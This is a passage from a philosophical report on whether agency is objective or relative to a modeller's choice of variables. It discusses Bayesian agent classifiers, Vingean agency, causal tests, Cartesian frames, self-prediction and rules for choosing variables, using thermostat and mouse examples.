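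If we average over error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, the lower bound falls slowly. When there is a single best move at each step, matching a device for T steps reduces the agent mixture's probability by a further factor of T + 1, or about ten more bits after 1,000 steps.

Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. Suppose the modeller divides each device's weight by the number of steps its computation takes. If simulating an agent's planning takes a million steps, the simulating device loses about 20 bits. For c = 10, this raises the ceiling from about a thousand to 1 to about a billion to 1. The ceiling keeps rising as the record gets longer, because a longer record needs more planning.

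But they warn that with this prior "everything may look like an agent". The modeller divides a device's weight by its running time but ignores the time an agent spends planning. Suppose a device has a 40-bit description, and describing its behaviour as a goal adds 10 bits. The device keeps the higher weight only if it runs for fewer than 2^10 steps, or about a thousand. If it runs for longer, it looks more like an agent whose goal is to behave like that device.

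To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose lowering the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to, for example, 2^−2ℓ. The 50-bit goal then has a weight of 2^−100, and the device keeps the higher weight unless it runs for more than 2^60 steps. This restores the distinction in the example, but they don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor would move the boundary.

If the modeller penalised agents as well as devices for planning time, an agent and the device that simulates it would receive the same penalty. The penalties would cancel out and bring back the c-bit ceiling. The modeller can escape the ceiling only by penalising planning less in an agent than in a device. This makes sense for a human observer, who can ask what she would do in somebody's place much more easily than she can trace that person's neurons. Orseau and colleagues also mention priors suited to an observer's own computing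 limits and background knowledge. Nozick's Martians find physics effortless, so they would have no reason to give agents this advantage.

### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

In *Belief in intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what he expects to observe if he believes that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell them apart by their moves, since for either player he would guess the best move he could find himself. But he expects Kasparov to win.

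His other example is a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. If there are 12 junctions with three ways to go at each, the friend could take more than 500,000 routes. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he doesn't need to know where they started. Usually we can predict where something will end up only by working through the steps or by using a formula that would also give us the steps. The passenger can do neither, and bases his prediction only on knowing that his friend wants to get him there and is able to.

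Readers objected that, even without intelligence, we can sometimes predict an outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Someone who launches a pinball can't calculate its bounces but knows it will end up in the hole. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. One reply was that the chances at each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will go, but to predict Kasparov's result we need to know that he is trying to win.

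The reply works only for an observer who can predict Kasparov's moves no better than a weak player could. Someone who knew how likely each player was to make each move in every position could calculate the chance of a win, just as one calculates the path of a pinball. Kasparov would then be no different from the pinball, at least for the purposes of prediction.

Abram Demski discusses this disappearance for *Vingean agency*, a concept he names after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He has little reason to track her beliefs separately from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob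 becomes smarter than Alice, he can predict what she will do, and her Vingean agency disappears.

When an observer gets better at prediction, the classifier's probability of agency can rise while Vingean agency falls. A chess student who gets better at finding winning moves will predict more of Kasparov's moves by assuming that he wants to win. This improves the agent hypotheses, so the classifier gives a higher probability of agency. But Kasparov has less Vingean agency relative to her, because she can now predict his moves as well as the result. Better predictions lower the classifier's probability only when they come from device hypotheses, but they lower Vingean agency whatever their source.

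A commenter on Demski's post asks why this should be a problem, since the density of helium is still a useful concept for explaining why a balloon rises, even if someone with enough computing power could follow every molecule instead. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) similarly suggests that concepts like belief are meaningful only in approximate theories. Demski replies to the commenter that he wants to explain how agency depends on uncertainty, and compares trying to understand agency without uncertainty to trying to understand entropy without it.

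He also suggests that agency might just be Vingean agency from some perspective. He understands how ants find the food in his house, so they have little Vingean agency for him, but he can easily take a more naive view on which they simply find it. On this proposal, something doesn't stop being an agent when a clever observer can predict it, because the naive perspective is still available. But the proposal also makes agents of the pinball and the thermostat, whose switching is unpredictable to anyone who can't forecast the weather.

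### Calculating the result of an experiment

Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses only the probabilities that result from interventions, such as how often the mouse on the ice goes left when the cheese is usually on the left. An experimenter finds these probabilities by moving the cheese and watching the mouse, but a Martian could calculate them from the mouse's neurons. If both use the same variables and interventions and make no mistakes, they get the same probabilities. They therefore draw the same arrows, label the same variables as decisions, and reach the same verdict on whether the mouse is an agent.

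Greater predictive power can still correct mistakes. The experimenter has a limited number of runs, so he may miss a small change in the mouse's habits or stop before the mouse has learned where the cheese is. The Martian can calculate what the mouse would eventually do, so he is more likely to reach the verdict that the definition implies.

Dennett's answer to Nozick also works better as a claim about interventions than as a claim about compression. The market would behave the same if the stockbroker placed the same order with different finger movements, but it might behave differently if he changed the order. Dennett makes a similar point about a sign offering a free lunch in a restaurant window. Whether it draws a crowd depends more on what passers-by understand it to mean than on its colour or lettering, so it should work better in New York than in Tokyo. He holds that anyone who discovers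 such a predictive pattern has discovered a causal power. Martians could test these claims in their simulations and would get the same results as us.

A modeller who knows more may add variables to the model, which can change the causal verdict. If the Martian can foresee when the mouse will slip, he may add slipping, but the mouse's choice still counts as a decision because it still adapts to where the cheese usually is. If he adds the mouse's memories of earlier runs, the choice no longer counts as a decision, as happened with the bandit algorithm. An experimenter who knew only the mouse's outward behaviour would probably not have thought to include those memories.

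### Crossing out the options not taken

A Cartesian frame doesn't include a forecast of what the agent will do, so a better forecast need not affect it. But a modeller who knows which option the agent will take may see no point in keeping the others. For example, a modeller who is certain that the person with the umbrella will carry it only in rain might delete all the rows except that one.

| | Rain | Sun |
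|---|---|---|
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Her one option can't both guarantee a fact and rule it out, so she controls nothing. Yet she can observe every fact, including whether she has an umbrella, which she couldn't observe in the full frame. This is because any two options she might combine are the same one, and combining it with itself changes nothing. A falling stone with one "option" observes everything in the same trivial way.

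Even a partial forecast of her behaviour can remove her control. Suppose the modeller knows only that she will carry the umbrella if it rains. She can then either always carry it or carry it only in rain. Both options lead to the same world when it rains, so no fact can hold throughout one row and fail throughout the other. By Garrabrant's definition she controls nothing, though she still has to decide whether to carry the umbrella on sunny days.

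If she had promised to carry the umbrella only in rain, the modeller would also have deleted the other rows and got the same matrix. The matrix doesn't record whether she gave up her options or somebody predicted that she wouldn't use them. Someone whose friends can predict her perfectly may still be able to leave the umbrella at home. A modeller who wants the frame to describe what she could do should therefore not delete an option just because she won't take it.

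### Predicting one's own choice

The question becomes harder when the agent makes the forecast herself. If a driver is sure she will take the country road and deletes the other roads from her own matrix, she has nothing left to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can predict her own action while deciding what to do. According to the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, she can't assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to do it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among those who accept the thesis and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who reject it.

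In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defends a weak version. While the driver is deliberating, she may be certain that she will take exactly one of the roads, but she can't be certain which, or even rule any of them out. For Levi, what someone fully believes determines what is seriously possible for her. If the driver were certain that she wouldn't take the highway, taking it would no longer be a serious possibility. This matches the practice of deleting every row that the agent is sure not to choose.

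A stronger version also rules out probabilities short of certainty. Spohn and Levi support it with an argument about betting, which *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) examines critically. Their argument assumes that a person's probabilities are tied to the odds at which she would bet. Suppose someone offers the driver a ticket that pays £1 if she takes the highway. If she doesn't mind which road she takes, she will pay 90p for the ticket and take the highway to collect the £1. If she much prefers the country road, she won't pay even 10p. The price she accepts depends on what she would gain from the bet and how much she likes each road, so it can't measure how likely she thinks she is to take the highway.

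Spohn and Levi also argue that such a probability would be useless. To compare the roads, the driver needs to know the chance of rain and how much she would enjoy each road in each kind of weather. Her probability of taking a road doesn't enter the calculation.

Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts both kinds of argument and proposes several uses for these probabilities. The betting argument seems weak. A bet that gives the driver a reason to take the highway may change her choice, but this doesn't show that she has no probability for it, just as water still has a temperature when a hot thermometer warms it. A friend who knows the driver's habits can bet on her route without influencing it, and the driver may know everything the friend knows. It would be odd if she lost this knowledge whenever she started to think about the journey. The probability could also help her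 with other decisions, such as whether to arrange to meet someone on the country road.

Vavova instead describes the thesis as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating. On this version, a deliberator can still have such predictions. The driver may be 95 per cent sure, from past experience, that she will take the country road, and still compare all three roads on their merits.

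This figure doesn't remove any option from her matrix, so she keeps her control whether or not Hájek is right about intermediate probabilities. Only certainty could remove it, and only if she accepts Levi's link between what she is certain of and what is possible for her. She could reject that link, since most people are certain that they won't put a hand in the fire but still think they could. She also has a good reason to keep the other roads in her matrix. If she expects to take the country road because it is the best, her forecast depends on comparing it with the other roads, which she can't do after deleting them.

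*Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a further claim about freedom, that full information about an agent and her situation won't always be enough to predict her choice, even if she doesn't choose by chance. This can happen without freedom. Suppose a machine has a red and a green lamp, and lights whichever one the latest announced forecast didn't name. A Martian can predict it perfectly as long as he keeps his forecast secret, but no announced forecast can come true. If a system predicts itself and then does the opposite, its forecast is always part of its own input, so no amount of computing power will make the forecast correct.

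The Martians also have to make choices, such as whether to bet against the human about Mrs Gardner's visitors. Dennett argues that anyone who observes, theorises and communicates must view himself as an intentional system, though he can also take the physical stance towards himself. A Martian could calculate from his own physics that he will accept the bet, but while he is still deciding, he has to treat refusing as possible.

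## Whether one choice of variables is correct

A verdict about agency can depend on the modeller's variables even when some variables are better than others. Abel and colleagues infer from this dependence that the choice is arbitrary. Some theorists of living systems reply that a cell partly determines the correct choice by making its own boundary. Philosophers of causation often take a middle view and look for rules that favour some variables over others. The middle view has the best case, although its rules exclude bad variables better than they identify a single best set.

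### Four conditions and what each one needs

The four commitments in a reference frame match Abel and colleagues' four conditions for agency. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue for each commitment in turn.

Abel and colleagues take their example for the boundary from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, it may be part of what she acts and observes with, depending on what she is doing. A learning program that runs on a neural network presents a similar problem. A modeller can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and even the program's best policy can depend on that choice. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that moving the boundary only changes which system is being discussed,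 since the person and the person with a stick are two different systems, and they rest their case on the other three conditions as well.

A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it isn't, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues use causal models to tell such cases apart in general, and they claim that one plausible set of variables sometimes reveals an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer with its blueprint doesn't quite show this, because all three models of it contain an agent. The bandit algorithm is a better example, because whether the causal procedure finds an agent in it depends on how the modeller describes the first round.

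Goals are too easy to attribute. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room at 20°C, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. The modeller therefore needs a principle for excluding empty goals, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help with prediction. Adaptation also needs a standard. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh held in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

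Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work. A proof would have to justify a conclusion about every system, whereas their premises cover only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or just some cases. An agent must also meet all four conditions at once, so a system that fails one of them in every plausible frame is a non-agent in all of those frames, however much the other three vary. Dennett's lectern, for example, could count as adaptive only if the modeller treated something like its warming in the sun as behaviour. A healthy adult human, by contrast, probably meets all four conditions in any plausible frame. Such verdicts still need a frame, but they don't depend on which plausible frame the modeller uses.

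### Relative, arbitrary and subjective

Speed is relative to a reference frame, but it isn't subjective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We have to choose a reference frame before we can say how fast she is going. Once we have chosen one, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, tastes or intelligence, so a speed camera beside the track would register 105 km/h whoever had installed it.

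Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary is a further question. A choice is arbitrary if no reason favours one option over the others. The train is the convenient frame for estimating when the passenger will reach the buffet car, and the ground is more convenient for estimating how badly she would be hurt if she jumped off. However, someone who understands both Celsius and Fahrenheit may have no reason to prefer either for writing down a temperature.

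In the causal test, whether the mouse's choice counts as a decision depends on the set of variables and interventions, but two careful experimenters who use the same set will get the same answer. The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is subjective as well as relative, because it depends on the observer's prior weights, but it needn't be arbitrary. An engineer who has seen the circuit diagrams of similar triangles has a reason for the weight she gives to a circuit that repeats the last move.

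If two plausible choices of variables give different verdicts, the verdict is relative to that choice. The choice is arbitrary only if there is no reason to prefer one set over the other. For example, one set may turn out to be defective on closer inspection, which is a reason to use the other. Or both may be sound but answer different questions, as when one modeller asks about an installed thermostat and another asks about the thermostat together with its designers. The question then determines which set to use.

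Abel and colleagues ask how to choose an appropriate frame and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. If some such principle is defensible, the choice isn't arbitrary, and they come close to conceding this. Perhaps they mean only that the system doesn't determine the choice. That claim is much easier to defend, but it amounts to saying that the verdict is relative to the frame.

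A physicist can convert a speed from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 100 km/h, but Abel and colleagues give no such rule for verdicts about agency. Partial rules exist for particular formalisms, such as the theorem about control in coarse and fine worlds.

### Systems that make their own boundaries

Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that an observer can divide most things however she likes. She can call a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", but no process holds these things together or marks them off from the rest of the office. Something physical connects the parts of a clock or a planetary system, but what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on what somebody uses it for. They think people usually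 call robots agents on no better grounds than these.

Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. On this account, it is a fact independent of any observer that the system's processes keep one another going. A living cell's contents, for example, make the membrane that holds them together. If the cell stops repairing its membrane, its contents leak out and the repairs can't resume, whichever variables a biologist has chosen.

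One argument against making agency depend on an observer is that it leads to an infinite regress. If an agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, the observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on. This counts against the claim that a system becomes an agent because somebody describes it as one, but not against the claim that verdicts are relative to descriptions, since a verdict can hold relative to a description that nobody has written down. Similarly, a passenger can move at 5 km/h relative to a train even if nobody has thought of measuring her speed.

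The account also leaves the modeller with choices. A beaver maintains its dam, and the dam helps to keep the beaver alive, so a biologist who looks for processes that sustain one another must decide whether the dam is part of the system. The condition that an agent be the source of its activity raises further difficulties, which Barandiaran and colleagues discuss. One proposal is that the agent supplies the energy. This fits a cell that pumps ions through its membrane, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still seems to act. Another proposal is to test statistically whether changes inside the system come before changes outside it. Such tests rely on assumptions, for instance that the statistical properties of the system's behaviour stay the same throughout the record.

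Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and argues that such systems ground a form of causation specific to agents. If he is right, biology contains a real division, but it differs from any that the tests in this report were designed to find. A frozen go-playing network doesn't maintain itself, so it isn't an agent in this sense, though the best short way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to win. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a term that we ascribe to them. The word may well be used in both ways, since self-maintenance is a characteristic of the cell, while we ascribe the wish to win to the network.

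### A law of the agent's own

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to judging agents from the outside at all. They argue that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act, and that an outside observer's interpretation may vary with the kind of agency the observer has in mind. They look instead for something inside the system that starts an action.

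Their model has a base level of physical quantities and a higher level that depends on it. Normally the higher level can do no work of its own. If the higher-level state X is a function b(x) of the base state x, then any law that mentions X can be rewritten with b(x) in its place, and X drops out. To avoid this, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of symbols, c, which specifies an equation that the higher-level functions ought to satisfy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error, and the base level adjusts itself to reduce that error. The symbols follow a law of their own, P. Leaving out the surroundings, the model is

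x(t + 1) = p(x(t), error(c(t), x(t)))
c(t + 1) = P(c(t)).

For example, let the base quantities be a = 3 and b = 2, and let the higher-level functions be X(d) = a × d and Y(d) = d + b. Suppose the symbols specify that applying Y and then X should give the same result as applying X and then Y. The first order gives 3d + 6 and the second gives 3d + 2, so the error is 4. Feedback lowers a to 1, which removes the error, and the system comes to rest. P then replaces the equation with another, that applying X twice should give the same result as applying Y once. For d = 1 the two sides are 1 and 3, so the error returns and the system starts to move again. Neither a nor b triggered the change. For Ohmura and colleagues, a law such as P acts as the "I" that initiates an act, and whether a system contains one is a fact about its mechanism.

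But the model depends on how the modeller separates the base variables from everything else. The symbols have to be outside the base, but any real system must store them physically. A modeller who counts that storage as part of the base can write a single law for x and c together, and the higher level then drops out again, by the argument about b(x). Ohmura and colleagues would answer that the separation is principled because the symbols are discrete and the base quantities are continuous. This won't help with a digital controller, which stores its measurements in discrete form too.

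The equations also don't specify what P is. It could be a timer that steps through a fixed list of equations, which few people would call an "I". Ohmura and colleagues admit that they haven't fully explained how a system could settle on meaningful goals by itself, and that nobody yet knows how to intervene on such symbols in a brain. They also treat finding the boundary between the system and its environment as a separate problem, which they assume is solved.

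### Systems that change what they can distinguish

The tests for agency all begin with a fixed list of variables. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that some living systems can rebuild the variables, the ways of measuring and acting, and the norms on which their future survival depends. They call this open-endedness. Suppose a bacterium has no receptor for a certain sugar, so the amount of that sugar in the water never affects which way it swims. If its descendants acquire a receptor, they can respond to the amount. A model that listed only the variables the original bacterium responded to could not represent the new behaviour.

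For López-Díaz and Gershenson, agency begins when a self-maintaining system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They don't require every agent to be open-ended. They reject any test that finds an agent wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all have stable or recurring behaviour. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, whereas the parts of an organism help maintain the whole that lets them keep working. López-Díaz and Gershenson take this fact about organisms to be true regardless of the observer's interests.

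The bacterium example suggests a partial answer, which is that the right variables are those the system itself distinguishes. If two amounts of sugar never make any difference to the original bacterium, they are the same value for it. But a biologist can discover this only by varying the sugar, and so must already have variables that draw finer distinctions than the bacterium does. The biologist also has to choose which differences to test for a response.

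The formal part of their theory also depends on choices. It consists of diagrams of how an organism's processes of fabrication and assembly produce one another. Deleting relations from a full diagram gives weaker kinds of organisation, which López-Díaz and Gershenson place in a partial order. They interpret the diagrams using Aristotle's four kinds of cause, which they call "assignments within an explanatory model" that can change with scale and with the phenomenon under study. An enzyme, for example, is the efficient cause of a reaction it speeds up, but it is material when the cell breaks it down for parts. The modeller chooses the diagram, but experiments must then show whether a real organism is organised that way.

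### Rules for choosing variables

Causation itself may be relative to a choice of variables. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), the philosopher James Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables and later removed the relativity from his most general notion of a cause. A modeller who tried to do the same for agency would have to restrict the definition to good sets of variables. The definition would be far too broad if a system needed only one set of variables in which an agent appears, because merging two temperatures is enough to make a thermostat with a fixed rule appear to adapt. No system would qualify if an agent had to appear in every set, because anyone can drop the variable that represents the decision.

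Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, begins with the same observation as Abel and colleagues, that many methods of causal inference give different results when the variables change. But he assumes that some choices are better for causal analysis, and he defends several criteria for recognising them. Other work attributes to him the constraint that a cause must be something one can intervene on in a well-defined way. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates this constraint with total cholesterol, which combines types of cholesterol that can affect the heart differently. An instruction to raise somebody's total cholesterol is ambiguous because the effect depends on which type goes up. The ambiguity would remain even in a perfect experiment with no random error.

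Kenton and colleagues add their own advice on choosing variables, because their procedure can't choose them. The variables should represent things that an agent might use or value. It should be clear how to measure and set each one, including each mechanism. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

Suppose a modeller records a room's temperature in tenths of a degree and also keeps a separate variable for whether the room is cold or warm. Leave-one-out discovery requires the experimenter to change the exact temperature while holding the cold-or-warm variable fixed. This is impossible for a change from 5°C to 25°C, because the room would not stay "cold". A modeller who refines a variable must therefore replace the coarser version with the finer one rather than keep both.

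This advice excludes badly formed variables but rarely selects among well-formed ones. All three models of the thermometer seem to comply with it. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a related objection to an earlier version of Woodward's theory. She argues that the theory places no effective limits on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one or favours explanations that are too abstract. For example, a variable with just two values, "something happened that turns on the heating" and "nothing did", would match a thermostat's switching perfectly but explain almost nothing about why it turned on the heating.

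Dennett's criterion for believers suggests another possible rule, which is to choose variables by how useful they are for prediction. A modeller can check this, but different people want to predict different things. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* is more practical and justifies variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. A householder who can't measure the voltage in the thermostat's relay has a good reason to leave it out, but someone with a voltmeter may not share that reason.

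### Null cases

A modeller can also apply a test to a system known to lack agency and see whether it gives a false positive. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, does this with small artificial worlds. He measures agency partly by empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of actions can affect later events. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about whichever of two outcomes it chooses has one bit of empowerment.

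One null case is a system that moves but has only one available action. Its empowerment is correctly zero whether the modeller looks one, two or three steps ahead. In the other null case, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the system's actions have no effect. A modeller who treats the schedule as part of the situation calculates zero bits of empowerment, while one who mistakes it for the system's action calculates one bit. The second modeller has made an error, not just chosen a different frame, because nothing inside the system can change the schedule.

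The same check applies to Ohmura and colleagues' self-determining agent. If the symbols change because of a clock outside the system, the modeller has mistaken a schedule for the agent's own law. But the check works only if the modeller can find out what controls the clock. Tsiokos knew this because he had built the world. For a natural system, finding out whether a variable is an action or part of a schedule may be as hard as the original question.

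Tsiokos also gives a clear case in which a measurement depends on the modeller's choices without being wrong. He compares two worlds that differ only in whether the effect of a move depends on when the system makes it. Median empowerment over one step is 1.05 bits in both worlds. Over two steps, it is 1.66 bits in the world where timing matters and 1.12 bits in the other. A modeller who looked only one step ahead would get the correct one-step figure but miss the difference between the worlds. Tsiokos accepts that all his measures are relative to a horizon and to what the modeller counts as the outside world, but he denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". His denial is reasonable because the worlds determine the numbers once the modeller has made those choices.

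### Two rules and one thermostat

We can apply the requirement of well-defined interventions and the rule of predictive usefulness to the thermostat that turns on the heating only when the room is freezing. It follows a fixed rule when the values are "freezing", "cool" and "warm", but merging "freezing" and "cool" into "cold" made it look like an agent. In every hundred hours, the room is freezing for 50 and cool for 10 in the harsh climate, and freezing for 10 and cool for 30 in the mild climate.

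The requirement that interventions be well defined counts against merging "freezing" and "cool" into the single value "cold". "Make the room cold" is ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol", because the heating comes on if the room is freezing but stays off if it is only cool. The three-valued reading and a reading in tenths of a degree both avoid this ambiguity.

Predictive usefulness gives the same answer for a householder who wants to know each hour whether the heating is on. With three values she is always right. With two values, her best guess is that the heating is on whenever the room is cold in the harsh climate, and always off in the mild one. Each guess is wrong in 10 hours out of a hundred. Recording tenths of a degree would not improve on three values. Neither criterion separates the three-valued reading from the finer one on accuracy, but this tie is harmless because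 the thermostat has a fixed rule on both.

A fuel supplier, by contrast, wants only the total number of hours the heating runs, and his records show only whether the room was cold or warm. In the harsh climate the heating is on for 83 per cent of the cold hours, so from 60 cold hours he correctly calculates 50 hours of heating. Splitting "cold" would not make his predictions more useful and would require data he does not have, so the two rules give different answers in his case.

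Intervention and prediction favour the same variables if the forecasts must cover changes to the system, but they may favour different ones if the modeller expects everything to continue as before. If new insulation turns 20 of the freezing hours into cool ones, the room is still cold for 60 hours out of a hundred. The supplier therefore still expects 50 hours of heating, but the true figure is now 30. The causal definition of agency concerns what a system would do after a change, so anyone who applies it has a non-arbitrary reason to split "cold" into "freezing" and "cool" and to reject the verdict that the thermostat adapts.

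Neither rule determines whether the model should include the thermostat's designers. An experimenter can intervene on the heater in a well-defined way whether or not the model includes them. Whether including them improves prediction depends on whether the modeller wants to forecast this thermostat or next year's.
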